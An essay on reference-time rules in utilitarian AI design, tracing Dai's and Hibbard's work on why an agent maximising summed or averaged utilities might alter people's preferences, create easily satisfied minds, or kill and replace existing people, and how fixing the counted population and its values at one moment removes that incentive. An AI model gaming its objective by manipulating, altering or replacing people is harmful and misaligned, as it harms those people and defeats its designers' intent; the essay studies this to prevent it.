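# Fixing whose utilities count: reference-time rules against creating easily satisfied people

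## Adding up people's utilities, and why the list of people matters

Reference-time rules are a proposed safeguard for powerful decision-makers, especially artificial agents, that aim to maximise the combined utilities of a set of people. Such a rule counts the people alive at a stated moment, the reference time, instead of whoever would exist in the future being evaluated. Otherwise, an agent with power over the population could raise its score by creating people who are easy to satisfy. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) builds a rule of this kind into the equations of a proposed AI design.

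That design and its rivals exist only on paper. Some are sets of equations, and others are only arguments about what an agent with a given goal would do. Hibbard concedes that nobody could compute the equations exactly with the resources of this universe, so a working system would have to approximate them. For now, researchers can study the goal itself and which futures an agent with that goal would prefer.

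### Utilities and histories

A history is a complete course of events, past and future. A utility function gives each history a number, with higher numbers for histories that rank higher. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) ranks whole histories because present choices, even about something like next year's budget, affect people who are not yet born and influence how many people there will be and which ones.

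An agent inside the world sees only part of a history. In Hibbard's framework, the agent takes an action and receives an observation at each time step, and it has only the record of these to work from. It therefore needs a model of the world that gives the probability of each possible outcome of each action. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Hibbard gives the example of a robot police officer who watches a gunman aim at a victim. The utility is 0 if both die, 0.8 if only the gunman dies and the victim is unhurt, and 1 if nobody is shot. With Hibbard's made-up probabilities, shooting at the gunman has an expected utility of 0.764 and holding fire has 0.36, so the robot shoots.

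The designer chose those numbers, but a person's numbers can come from their own preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if someone's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, there is a utility function such that the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Two of the conditions are that the person can compare any two gambles, and that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The other two govern how preferences respond when probabilities change.

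Utility in this sense measures satisfied preference, not pleasure. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) illustrates the difference with the experience machine, an imaginary device that simulates a life of great pleasure. Hedonists, who hold that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, must accept that plugging in would make one's life go better. Most people recoil from this, mainly because they want to do things in the real world rather than merely seem to do them. On the rival view, it matters whether people get what they want, not whether they feel that they have.

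Whether utility means preference satisfaction or pleasure matters for any rule that relies on people alive at one date. A person can want the forests to survive for three centuries, and a history in which they do will satisfy that wish even though the person will be long dead. So we can rank events in the far future by the preferences of today's population, but not by their pleasures, since they will have none by then. The choice also affects whether "easy to satisfy" describes someone who wants little or wants what already exists, as on the preference reading, or someone who feels good whatever happens, as on the pleasure reading.

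A third usage of "utility" is common in population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. Blackorby and colleagues use utility to mean how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. They point out that this can differ from the person's actual preferences, because people are sometimes irrational, altruistic or badly informed. Hibbard's agent instead uses whatever value a person would assign to a history, whether the motive is selfish or altruistic.

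### Four ways of combining utilities

The counted set D contains the n people whose utilities enter the calculation. Each person i in D assigns a utility u_i(h) to history h, and the agent has to combine these utilities into a single score for h. The table shows four ways to do this and applies each to two histories containing the same three people.

| Method | Score of history h | History A: 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | History B: 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
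|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | u_1(h) + … + u_n(h) | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Average | the sum divided by n | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | the smallest u_i(h) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Concave average | the average of f(u_i(h)), where f is the square root | 0.74 | 0.77 |

An agent that maximises the sum or the average picks history A, in which two people do very well and one does badly. If it maximises the minimum or the concave average instead, it picks history B.

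A concave function climbs more and more slowly. With the square root, raising someone's utility from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.13 to that person's contribution, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 0.05, so the agent gains more by helping people who are worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the general form, which raises each person's welfare to a power between 0 and 1 before adding. The square root is the case where that power is one half. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism.

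Using the minimum goes back to John Rawls's theory of justice, though Rawls applied it to basic goods such as liberties and income, not to welfare. Hibbard rejects it because an agent that maximised the minimum would act only to help the least contented person, which no existing society does, however progressive. The agent would also have no reason to choose one history over another if one person gave every history a 0, since every history would then score 0. Hibbard settles on the concave average as a compromise and likens it to progressive taxation.

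### No common unit

All four methods treat one person's 0.6 as comparable with another's, but nothing in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports that. Preferences determine a utility function only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as the same temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose Ann gives history x a utility of 3 and history y a utility of 1, while Ben gives x a 1 and y a 2. The sums are 4 for x and 3 for y, so x has the higher total. If we multiply Ben's numbers by ten, they still describe the same preferences, but the sums become 13 for x and 21 for y, so y has the higher total. Observing the choices Ann and Ben make for themselves would not show which of Ben's scales is right.

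The methods differ in how much comparability they need. The sum only requires that a gain of one unit mean the same for everybody. Each person's zero can be set anywhere, because adding 5 to all of Ben's numbers adds 5 to both totals and leaves their ranking unchanged. The minimum requires comparable levels, because it depends on whether Ann is worse off than Ben. A sum of square roots requires comparable units, comparable levels and a meaningful zero, because shifting everybody's numbers before taking the roots can change the ranking.

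One solution is to impose a common scale. Hibbard admits that adding different people's utilities has no rigorous basis, but considers the alternative worse, because an agent that could not combine people's values would have to serve a single person, and if it were powerful enough, it would make that person a dictator. Hibbard's agent therefore accepts only values between 0 and 1 from each person, so nobody can add more than 1 to the total. Hibbard compares this to "one person, one vote".

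Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, use a stricter version. They rescale each person's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then add them. They show that this is the only method that satisfies a weakened set of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which says that no method for combining rankings alone can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Hibbard's limits don't require this rescaling, so a person can give every history a utility of 0.9. As long as the set of people counted stays the same, that person has no influence on the agent's choice, because 0.9 is added to every total.

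Any such scale may be unfair. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard objection to treating everybody's best outcome as equally good. Suppose one person is content with cheap food and another is satisfied only by caviar. If each gets what he or she wants, the rule scores them as equally well off, and it is far from obvious that a fair planner should. The philosopher Daniel Hausman used this objection to argue against equating wellbeing with satisfied preference. He claimed that the 0-to-1 rule is the only way to compare different people's preferences, that the rule is unfair, and that a conception of wellbeing that permits no acceptable comparison is untenable. Ruth Weintraub replies in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Hausman fails to establish the first claim, and that the third, if sound, would also undermine other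 plausible conceptions of the good. Her reply does not resolve the caviar case. The 0-to-1 scale is best seen as a convention that keeps any one person's preferences from outweighing everyone else's, and a designer who adopts it has made an ethical choice.

### When the agent's acts decide who exists

So far we have assumed that the same people appear in every history. The list of people then raises no difficulty, because D contains the same people for every option. It also doesn't matter whether the agent maximises the sum or the average. The average is the sum divided by n, so if n never changes, both rank all histories in the same order.

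The assumption fails when an act can cause or prevent a birth, or create people in some other way. Different histories then contain different people, and the sum and the average can rank those histories differently. De la Croix and Doepke (2021), in *A Soul's View of the Optimal Population Problem*, give a small example. In one outcome, two people each have a utility of 2. In the other, those two are just as well off, and a third person has a utility of 1. The sum rises from 4 to 5, while the average falls from 2 to about 1.67.

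The two verdicts correspond to two positions in population ethics. On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing in total, so adding a person whose life is worth living makes things better, other things equal. On the average view, an outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing per person, so adding someone below the existing average makes things worse, even if that person's life is good and nobody else is made worse off. De la Croix and Doepke observe that each view in effect assigns a utility to not being born, which is zero on the total view and the average utility of those alive on the average view. They regard both choices as arbitrary.

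When the population can vary, the choice of zero affects how sums rank outcomes, which it did not do while the population was fixed. If we subtract 2 from every utility in the example, the two-person outcome sums to 0 and the three-person outcome to −1, so their order reverses although nobody's preferences have changed. Population ethicists deal with this by setting zero at a neutral life, so that lives above zero are worth living and lives below it are not. On Hibbard's scale, zero is the lowest score a person can give, so counting an extra person can never lower the sum, however miserable that person is.

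An agent with such power over the population therefore needs a rule for who is in D. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the question of standing, and separates it from measurement (how to find out what each person values) and aggregation (how to combine the results). He argues that designers have to answer it at the outset, because any procedure they might delegate it to already has a membership. He compares this to the vote, which women in the United States and elsewhere first gained when men voted to give it to them. Designers do not always address the question openly. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, find that work on aligning AI with human values often combines different people's values implicitly or indirectly.

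Three rules for filling the counted set are in play:

- All-people rule: D contains everyone who ever exists in the history under judgement.
- Fixed-list rule: D contains the people alive at one reference time, and it never changes.
- Moving-date rule: D contains the people alive at a reference time that the agent updates now and then, or at every decision.

Suppose ten people are alive in 2030 and an eleventh may be born in 2031, and ignore everyone who lived earlier or might come later. Under the all-people rule, the agent counts eleven people when it judges a history that includes the birth and ten when it judges one that does not. With a fixed list dated 2030, it counts the same ten in both histories and keeps counting them after they die. An agent that updates the date at every decision also counts ten in both histories when it decides in 2030, but if the eleventh person is born, it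 will count eleven at its first decision after the birth.

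## How creating easily satisfied people raises the score

In May 2007, a user called DanielLC put a question to Felicifa, an online forum for utilitarians. Preference utilitarianism aims to make the universe match people's preferences, so wouldn't it be much easier to change the preferences than the universe? Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, reported the question and considered what a superintelligent AI would do if its designers gave it this utility function:

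U(h) = the sum of u_i(h) over every person i who exists in history h

Dai pointed out that an AI that follows the all-people rule and simply adds up utilities might kill everyone now alive and create new people whose preferences are easier to satisfy, or use its intelligence to persuade us to be more satisfied with the universe as it is. Dai then considered two other functions, U′ and U″, which count only the people alive at a particular time.

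The designers presumably want the AI to raise U by improving the world for the people in it. But the AI's actions also affect who those people are and what they want, so it can raise the score in three other ways. It can change existing people's values so that they rate the history more highly, add people who will rate it highly, or use replacement, which means removing existing people and creating others who score higher. An agent has a creation incentive whenever it would gain by adding easily satisfied people to the counted set, whether or not it removes anyone else.

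### Altering people's values

In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke imagines an extreme case, a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and installs strong preferences for whatever happens to be true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, the person will strongly want it to be even. Once everyone has plugged in, their preferences are as satisfied as they could be, although the machine has changed nothing outside their heads. Zinke adds in a footnote that the total would grow further if the machine also created new people.

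In the comments on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, a reader called Kutta objected that an AI cannot satisfy people by adjusting their preferences if they prefer to keep them as they are. Zinke considers the same objection and replies that the machine only has to remove the wish that nobody interfere first. It can then change the preference that this wish protected without violating any wish the person still has.

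Who is right depends on which values the agent uses. If it uses people's current values, it will count tampering as a loss, as Kutta says. But Dai's U doesn't specify which values count when a person's values change during a history. An agent that uses the later values won't count the tampering as a loss.

In 2001 Hibbard proposed that AI systems learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He later accepted that such a system might alter humans to make them express more happiness, and illustrated the point with a drawing of a robot performing brain surgery on the person it is supposed to help.

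Recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, have a milder version of the same incentive. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that a system trained to maximise engagement over a long period gains by shifting its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, for instance because more content is available for them. Engagement figures would not reveal the problem, because a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well as long as the user stayed engaged.

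They tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that optimised only for the next choice did so less. They also measured how far each system pulled users away from the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. By this measure, the long-term system did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than a system penalised for such shifts. The simulation shows that the incentive can shape a system's behaviour when preferences respond to content as the researchers assumed, but it doesn't show how strongly real recommenders change people.

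*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the analysis from recommenders to AI systems in general. In its model, a person's standard for judging outcomes can change, and the AI can influence that change, so the same event may score well by one standard and badly by another. The paper shows that existing methods for aligning AI with human preferences may systematically reward questionable kinds of influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the total shift a system may cause in a person's preferences over a given period and the size of any single shift. Such limits would not restrain an agent that creates people, because a new person has no earlier preferences to shift.

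### Adding and replacing people

Suppose two people exist and the agent has three options. It can serve them well (option A), neglect them and create ten new people who are perfectly satisfied (option B), or remove them and create the same ten (option C). The concave average uses the square root, as before.

| Option | Utilities | Sum | Average | Minimum | Concave average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
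| A: serve the two existing people | 0.9, 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| B: neglect them and create ten others | 0.2, 0.2, and ten at 1.0 | 10.4 | 0.87 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| C: remove them and create ten others | ten at 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Option B beats A easily on the sum and narrowly on the average. The concave average narrowly favours A because it gives more weight to the two people who have fallen to 0.2. If the agent creates thirteen people instead of ten, B overtakes A on this measure too, and with twenty, B's concave average is 0.95. The minimum favours A however many people the agent adds, because newcomers cannot raise the lowest score while the two neglected people still count.

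Option C beats A under all four methods, but it does not beat B on the sum, because the neglected people still contribute 0.4 between them. An agent that maximises the sum has no reason to remove someone with a positive score unless it can put that person's resources to better use, which it often could. If the food and space that keep the original two alive could instead support just one more new person, C would have eleven people and score 11, against 10.4 for B.

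The agent could also alter the two existing people until each gave the history a 1.0. The average, the minimum and the concave average would then all be 1.0, as high as in option C, but the sum would be only 2. Once everybody is perfectly satisfied, only adding people can raise the sum. With the other three methods, the agent would have no reason to prefer replacing people to altering them, unless replacing them was easier. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that it may cost more to make a human brain radically happier, which could take surgery or extensive drug treatment, than to build a happy digital mind (one that runs on computer hardware).

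The figures for option C leave out the two removed people, which applies if the agent judges a future only by the people alive in it. Under the all-people rule as defined earlier, they remain in D because they existed in that history. If each of them gives that history a 0, the sum is still 10, but the average and the concave average fall to 0.83 and the minimum falls to 0, so C now beats A only on the sum. The agent can make up for this by creating twelve more people under the average or twenty-four under the concave average, but no number is enough under the minimum.

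If the dead drop out of the average, an agent that maximises it can gain by killing, even without creating anybody. Removing the person at 0.8 in option A would raise the average from 0.85 to 0.9. In *Average Utilitarianisms*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka notes that several writers, including James Meade, have claimed that average utilitarianism requires killing people who are below the average. The claim holds for an average over the people alive at one time, but not for an average over everyone who ever lives, because killing people doesn't remove them from that. Hibbard's agent keeps the dead in D with a score of 0 because it might otherwise bring about the deaths of people with low scores.

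Philosophers discussed replacement long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1984 Dale Jamieson described an argument that a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive, as long as equally happy people take their place. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, gives a version he calls Suboptimal Earth. Someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings, and replace them with genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is right if it makes the sum of wellbeing over the whole future even slightly greater. Knutsson thinks the argument carries over well to prioritarianism, the view behind the concave average. The table supports this, since a concave function changes how many new people the agent needs, but some number is still enough.

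### When creation pays

Suppose n people exist and their average utility is m. The agent can create k people with utility s, but this will lower the existing people's average to m'. The new average over everybody is (nm' + ks) / (n + k). Creating the new people raises the average if this is greater than m. Multiplying both sides by n + k gives

nm' + ks > nm + km,

and collecting the terms for existing people on the right and those for new people on the left gives

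k(s − m) > n(m − m').

The right-hand side is the total loss to existing people. The left-hand side is the total amount by which the new people's utilities exceed the old average. In option B, that excess is 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 and the loss is 2 × 0.65 = 1.3, so creating the new people raises the score. At least nine new people are needed for this to happen.

For the sum, the agent compares nm' + ks with nm, and creation pays if

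ks > n(m − m').

The new people's utility counts in full here, not just the part above the old average, so two new people would outweigh the same loss of 1.3.

An agent scored on average utility gains nothing by creating people who are no better satisfied than the existing people were. If the new people are even slightly better satisfied, creating enough of them can outweigh any loss to existing people. On a 0-to-1 scale, an agent that can design people with a utility of 1.0 can do this whenever anyone in the existing population is less than fully satisfied, which is almost always the case. The number of new people needed grows in proportion to the existing population. If eight billion people fell from an average of 0.85 to 0.2, the agent would need about 35 billion perfectly satisfied new people to raise the average, and a little over five billion to raise the sum.

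It also matters whose utilities make up m. Hurka imagines that everyone who has lived so far had 100,000 units of happiness on average, and that lives from now on will contain only 90,000. On this scale, the best lives today contain about 1,000. Maximizing the average over every life ever lived would still require people to stop having children and let humanity die out. Counting a happy enough past can remove the incentive to create easily satisfied people, but it does so by treating excellent lives as a loss.

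The condition for the concave average is the same as for the ordinary average, with f(u) in place of every u. In the example, this raises the number of new people needed from nine to thirteen. The increase is modest because the new people are at the top of the scale, where the square root leaves their score at 1.0.

Suppose the agent replaces people and those removed no longer count. The average then rises whenever s is greater than m, however many new people there are, so the agent could improve its score by replacing the two people in option A with one person at 0.86. The sum rises if ks is greater than nm, so two new people at 1.0 would be enough.

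### What makes a person cheap to satisfy

If utility means preference satisfaction, the people who are easiest to satisfy want little or want what already exists. Shulman and Bostrom give an example of each. A digital mind might want only that someone press a particular red button at least once, or only that at least fourteen stars exist, which is already true.

Someone who gives every history a utility of 0.9 does not affect the agent's choice as long as the same people exist in every history. But if the agent decides whether this person will exist, it can add 0.9 to the total by creating them, without having to do anything for them afterwards. The ideal person for the agent to create is therefore one who is content with every history in which they exist.

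Some accounts of wellbeing would exclude such preferences. Philosophers have proposed leaving out unreasonable ones, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns, or including only preferences that the person endorses on reflection. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that these filters would help much. Humans want love, knowledge, companionship and achievement, and a designer could supply close analogues of all these in virtual reality to minds that endorse wanting them. A filter might increase the resources needed to satisfy each new person, but an agent could still create people who needed far fewer than we do. U also counts satisfying preferences that the agent itself created as a real gain, though whether it is one is a separate question.

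The incentive to create easily satisfied people exists whether utility means preference satisfaction or happiness. According to *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values*, a forum post on population ethics, an AI with conventional utilitarian goals would exterminate humanity in either case and create beings whose preferences are easier to satisfy or who are easier to make happy. Shulman and Bostrom note that boredom and tolerance gradually reduce the pleasure humans get from the same experience, and that designers of digital minds could leave such mechanisms out.

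The 0-to-1 scale does block one form of exploitation. Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain so much more from any sacrifice than others lose that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone else to them. On Hibbard's scale, a monster can add at most 1, like anyone else. But the scale doesn't limit the number of people. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the related observation that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as worthwhile as the best human life, but easy to imagine a population millions of times as large.

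### Power over who exists

Governments and parents influence how many people are born, but they have little control over what those people will want, and each child takes years to raise. The creation incentive is therefore weak for any decision-maker today. It would be stronger for an agent that could produce people quickly and choose their values, because that agent could increase k and s together.

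Shulman and Bostrom describe how far digital minds could take this. Software is easy to copy exactly, so given enough hardware, population growth that takes humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Someone who deletes a digital mind can also replace it immediately with a fully developed new one, while humans need nine months to produce a baby. Digital minds would probably also take fewer resources to sustain. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

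That ratio makes a large difference to the average in option B. If the resources the agent takes from the two existing people would support two new people who each need as much as a human, the average would be 0.6. This is below the 0.85 in option A, so an agent that maximises the average would leave the existing people alone. If the same resources would support 240 digital people, the average would be 0.99. An agent that maximises the sum would create new people even in the first case, because the sum would be 2.4, compared with 1.7 in option A.

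Utilitarianism seems to recommend killing in some cases, such as when a doctor could kill one patient and give the organs to five others. Knutsson reports that utilitarians often reply that killing is unlikely to be the best option in real life. This is plausible in the doctor's case, since the doctor might be caught and patients might start avoiding hospitals. The reply is much weaker for an agent that can predict the results of its actions and is powerful enough to replace a whole population, because nobody would be left to react.

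Another proposal, made by Christian Szegedy in a comment on Dai's post, is that an AI should never determine which new agents come into existence or what their goals are, and that all existing moral agents should share this task. This would rule out options B and C as described, but it would not remove the incentive. An agent that ran the economy or the health system would still affect who was born, and if it maximised U, it would have a reason to steer the people who make the decision. Those people might also misuse their power, for example by making copies of themselves to gain influence.

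### Would it be so bad?

Several of Dai's readers were not troubled by the milder outcomes. HalFinney wrote that there are probably strong limits to how far people can be persuaded, so an AI that talked them into liking the world as it is would not be a disaster. He also pointed to a long tradition of advice about learning to enjoy life as one finds it. Another reader, denisbider, said that according to Buddhism this is exactly what we want. John_Maxwell observed that his life was unimaginably good compared with a 1400s peasant's, yet he was only occasionally ecstatic, so a further rise in living standards might not make him much happier.

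As Nick_Tarleton replied, John_Maxwell's point is about feelings, while Dai's post is about preferences. A person might welcome being happier and still not want their real preferences to change. But changing a preference sometimes seems right. Zinke imagines a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sports. Zinke suggests a principle that would allow this but rule out the preference adjustment machine: satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only if that is impossible. She doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify this principle, because the reasons for it seem to come from values such as autonomy, and preference utilitarianism counts only the amount of preference satisfaction.

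Knutsson quotes Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian philosopher, who hopes that humans will one day step down in favour of wiser and happier beings, first genetically improved ones and later artificial intelligences. As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never favoured killing anyone to bring this about, and he may have a gradual and peaceful succession in mind.

Dai gave HalFinney two answers. In the first, a story, an AI that is not intelligent enough to persuade us builds a second, more powerful AI to advise it. The second AI modifies the first to be perfectly satisfied with the way things are. Both have then accomplished their mission, so they shut down and leave humanity unchanged. Dai took this to show that the goal is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with this goal would not keep it after examining itself. The story works only if the second AI counts the first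 among those it has to satisfy, and a designer could prevent that by counting only humans.

Dai's other answer, which is harder to avoid, is that the AI would modify us physically if there are strong limits to persuasion. HalFinney was relying on those limits to keep the outcome mild, but U gives the AI no reason to stop when it reaches them. U also doesn't guarantee the peaceful succession that Tännsjö may have in mind. Existing people's objections to a violent succession would lower their own scores by no more than 1 each, and the AI could make up the loss by creating more people.

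## Hibbard's design: fixing the people and their values at one time

Dai's function U goes wrong because the AI's actions determine who counts and what those people want. Hibbard's design fixes both the people and their values at a single moment, before the agent that maximises their utilities acts.

The design replaces his 2001 proposal and a 2008 version of it, under which any mind with much more than normal human intelligence must value "the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that the 2008 version also rewarded altering humans. He did not add that "all other intelligent minds" would include any minds the AI created. But *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, the paper he named as the replacement, deals with both problems, and chapter 7 of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* sets out the same design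 at greater length.

### An agent that watches and an agent that acts

Hibbard doubts that people can write down their values for an AI to serve. He cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had turned down. Many of the men readily explained why they preferred it. Hibbard would rather have a machine learn values from many observations, as translation software learns languages. But this requires a powerful AI, which is dangerous until it has learned what people value.

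His way out is to split the work between two agents. The learner, π_model, only observes. It collects a record h_m of everything up to time m and looks for the computer program that best explains it:

λ(h_m) = the program q with the highest value of P(h_m | q) × φ(q)

P(h_m | q) is the probability that q would produce this record, and φ(q) is a starting probability that is lower for longer programs, so the agent prefers a simple explanation to an equally good complicated one. The program it selects, q_m, simulates the world, including the people in it.

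To predict the results of actions, the simulation needs a record that includes some actions. Hibbard therefore gives each person a surrogate agent, which talks with that person and not with other surrogates. He argues that a surrogate that knows only one person cannot build a model of human society, and so cannot pose the danger a more widely informed AI would. π_model observes these conversations, along with people's interactions with one another and with physical objects.

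Hibbard also gives a short proof that π_model will report its simulation accurately. π_model picks the program that best fits a record that has already ended. Its report can't change that record, so distorting the report would not improve the fit. The proof covers only π_model, and the safety of the surrogates is an assumption.

At time m the designers switch on the other agent, π_act, which uses the simulation to choose actions. The people whose utilities count, the set D, are the humans alive at that moment, and Hibbard says the designers can compile an explicit list of them. He also uses D for the people who have surrogates, so a list of all humanity would require a surrogate for everyone on Earth.

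### Asking simulated people

The simulation involves chance, so running it forward from h_m can produce many different courses of events, each denoted z′. For each person d in D, h_d(z′) is the history of d's interactions with their surroundings in z′. π_act asks the simulated d to rate it from 0 to 1. If d is a young child, π_act asks the simulated parents or guardians instead.

Hibbard's notation for the answer has two slots: u_d(the point at which d is asked)(what d is judging). Equation 7.7 fills both from the same future:

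u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z′) w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

Each z″ is a continuation of z′ in which d hears the question and replies within a time limit, and w(z″) is the reply. Suppose the simulated Ann has a 50% chance of replying 0.9, a 30% chance of replying 0.7 and a 20% chance of not replying in time. The numerator is 0.45 + 0.21 = 0.66 and the denominator is 0.8, the probability that she replies in time, so Ann's score is 0.825. Dividing by 0.8 excludes the runs in which she doesn't reply in time.

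Equation 7.8 then averages over everyone on the list:

u(h′, z′) = Σ u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) / |D|, summing over every d in D

Here h′ is the agent's own record in that future, and |D| is the number of people in D. Since the agent cannot be sure which z′ corresponds to a given record, it weights each one by its probability. It scores every future time step this way and adds up the scores, discounting later steps. Hibbard wants the discount to be slight, so that long-term consequences count for a lot.

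A practical advantage of the procedure is that nobody needs to understand how the simulation represents a person's values, as long as the simulated people answer as the real ones would. The simulated people can also judge far more futures than a real person could.

Its flaw is in the first slot, where the simulated d answers as he or she is in z′, after everything the agent has done by then. In the earlier example, the two people score 0.9 and 0.8 if the agent serves them well, so Equation 7.8 gives that future 0.85. If the agent instead alters both people until they would answer 1.0 to anything, the equation gives that future 1.0, even though neither of them wanted to be altered.

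*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* contains a small model of the same fault. In it, Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. By his original values, the first exposure is worth −100. But that exposure turns him into a believer, who values each later one at +100. If the AI scores each moment by the values Bob has at that moment and plans more than two steps ahead, its best plan is always to convert him.

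### Asking them as they were

Hibbard's remedy is to change the first slot, so that the person who answers comes from one time and the future under judgement from another. π_act runs two copies of the simulation. It stops one at an earlier point, z_x, and the other at the end of z′. It then gives the simulated d from the earlier copy an interactive tour, with pictures and sound, of the world in the later one. The simulated d steers the tour and finally states a value. Four rounds of averaging turn such replies into a utility function:

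| Equation | What it averages over | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | d's possible replies | the score that d, as of z_x, gives z′ |
| 7.10 | the courses of events z_x that fit the record h_x | the score that d, as of h_x, gives z′ |
| 7.11 | everyone in D | the group's score for z′ |
| 7.12 | the courses of events z′ that fit the record h′ | V(h_m, h_x, h′) |

V stands for the function Hibbard calls u_human_values. Its three arguments are the record from which the agent learned its simulation, the moment at which people give their opinion, and the future they are judging. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes the function as simulated humans at h_x visualising the world of h′ and assigning values to it.

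Equation 7.13 then sets h_x equal to h_m, so the agent maximises V(h_m, h_m, h′). Every future gets its score from people as they were when π_act began. Hibbard keeps h_x as a separate argument because he later considers asking people at other times.

This is value anchoring, and it works because h_m is in the past. Nothing π_act does can change what people valued at h_m, only the future that they judge. If the agent plans to alter the two people, their unaltered selves still judge the result. If they would give that future a 0.3, it scores 0.3, however contented the altered people would be. Kutta objected to Dai that people who want to keep their preferences would count tampering as a loss. That is correct about this function, although it was not correct about U.

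Value anchoring does not forbid the agent from changing people's values. If people at h_m would welcome a change in their own values, the agent has a reason to bring it about. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) describes how current humans would value such futures as an interesting question and leaves it open.

The same idea appears elsewhere in AI safety research, usually for a single reward function. An agent that can rewrite its reward function may do so to collect more reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) recommends an "elegant solution", in which the agent simulates where each plan would lead and evaluates the result with its current or initial reward function. It credits several researchers, including Hibbard. Hibbard's own version evaluates results by the values of many people, so he also has to specify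 who those people are.

Hibbard grants that people judge a future less accurately from a tour than by living in it, but expects that in the aggregate they will give low values to catastrophes they can see. The tour covers only a short interval at the end of z′, so people would have to infer what led up to it, although the agent also scores the earlier steps. Hibbard also has π_act supply the software that produces the tour. This is harmless if the agent's definition fixes that software, but an agent that could choose it could raise its score by showing people the most flattering views.

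### The list and the reason for it

Section 7.5 of the book replaces the plain average with the concave one. Equation 7.15 is

u(h′, z′, h_x) = Σ f(u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′))) / |D|, summing over every d in D

where f is a concave function, like the square root in the earlier examples. (Strictly, Hibbard's conditions exclude the square root, because its slope is infinite at 0.) In 2019 Hibbard called this function "a hack", and added that there seem to be no good theoretical answers for human utility values.

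At the start of section 7.6, Hibbard writes that D is the set of humans at the time of h_m, not at the future time of h′, to avoid motivating the agent to create "new humans whose utility functions are more easily maximized". He likens this to the reason for taking people's values from h_m. He gives no proof or worked example.

*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) already contains the complete rule. Its rule counts the humans alive when the acting agent is created, a set called D_0 that the designers compile as an explicit list, and takes their values from the same moment. The paper also includes a concave function, and Hibbard gives the reason for D_0 in almost the words he used later. The book adds the separate argument h_x, the discussion of Rawls, and more detail about the tour. The 2012 paper won a prize for the best safety paper at its conference, but Hibbard wrote in 2019 that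 people had largely forgotten it.

### The three options again

We can now compare options A, B and C again, with D fixed as the two people who exist at the start. We assume for now that each of the two gives a 0 to a future from which the agent has removed them, and that neither cares either way about the ten newcomers.

| Option | Scores from members of D | Sum | Average | Minimum | Concave average |
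|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: serve the two existing people | 0.9, 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| B: neglect them and create ten others | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| C: remove them and create ten others | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Option A wins under all four methods, and it would still win if the agent created ten billion people instead of ten. When the calculation included everyone alive in the future, C beat A under all four methods and B beat A under two.

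Equation 7.15 shows why. The sum runs over the members of D and the agent divides it by the size of D, and both were settled at h_m. No term refers to anyone else. The earlier condition for creation to raise the average was k(s − m) > n(m − m′), where k newcomers have utility s and the average among the n existing people moves from m to m′. With a fixed list the newcomers add nothing to the total, so the left-hand side is 0 and the condition becomes

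m′ > m.

The AI gains from creating people only if the existing people rate the resulting future more highly. The number of new people and their satisfaction matter only as far as the existing people care about them.

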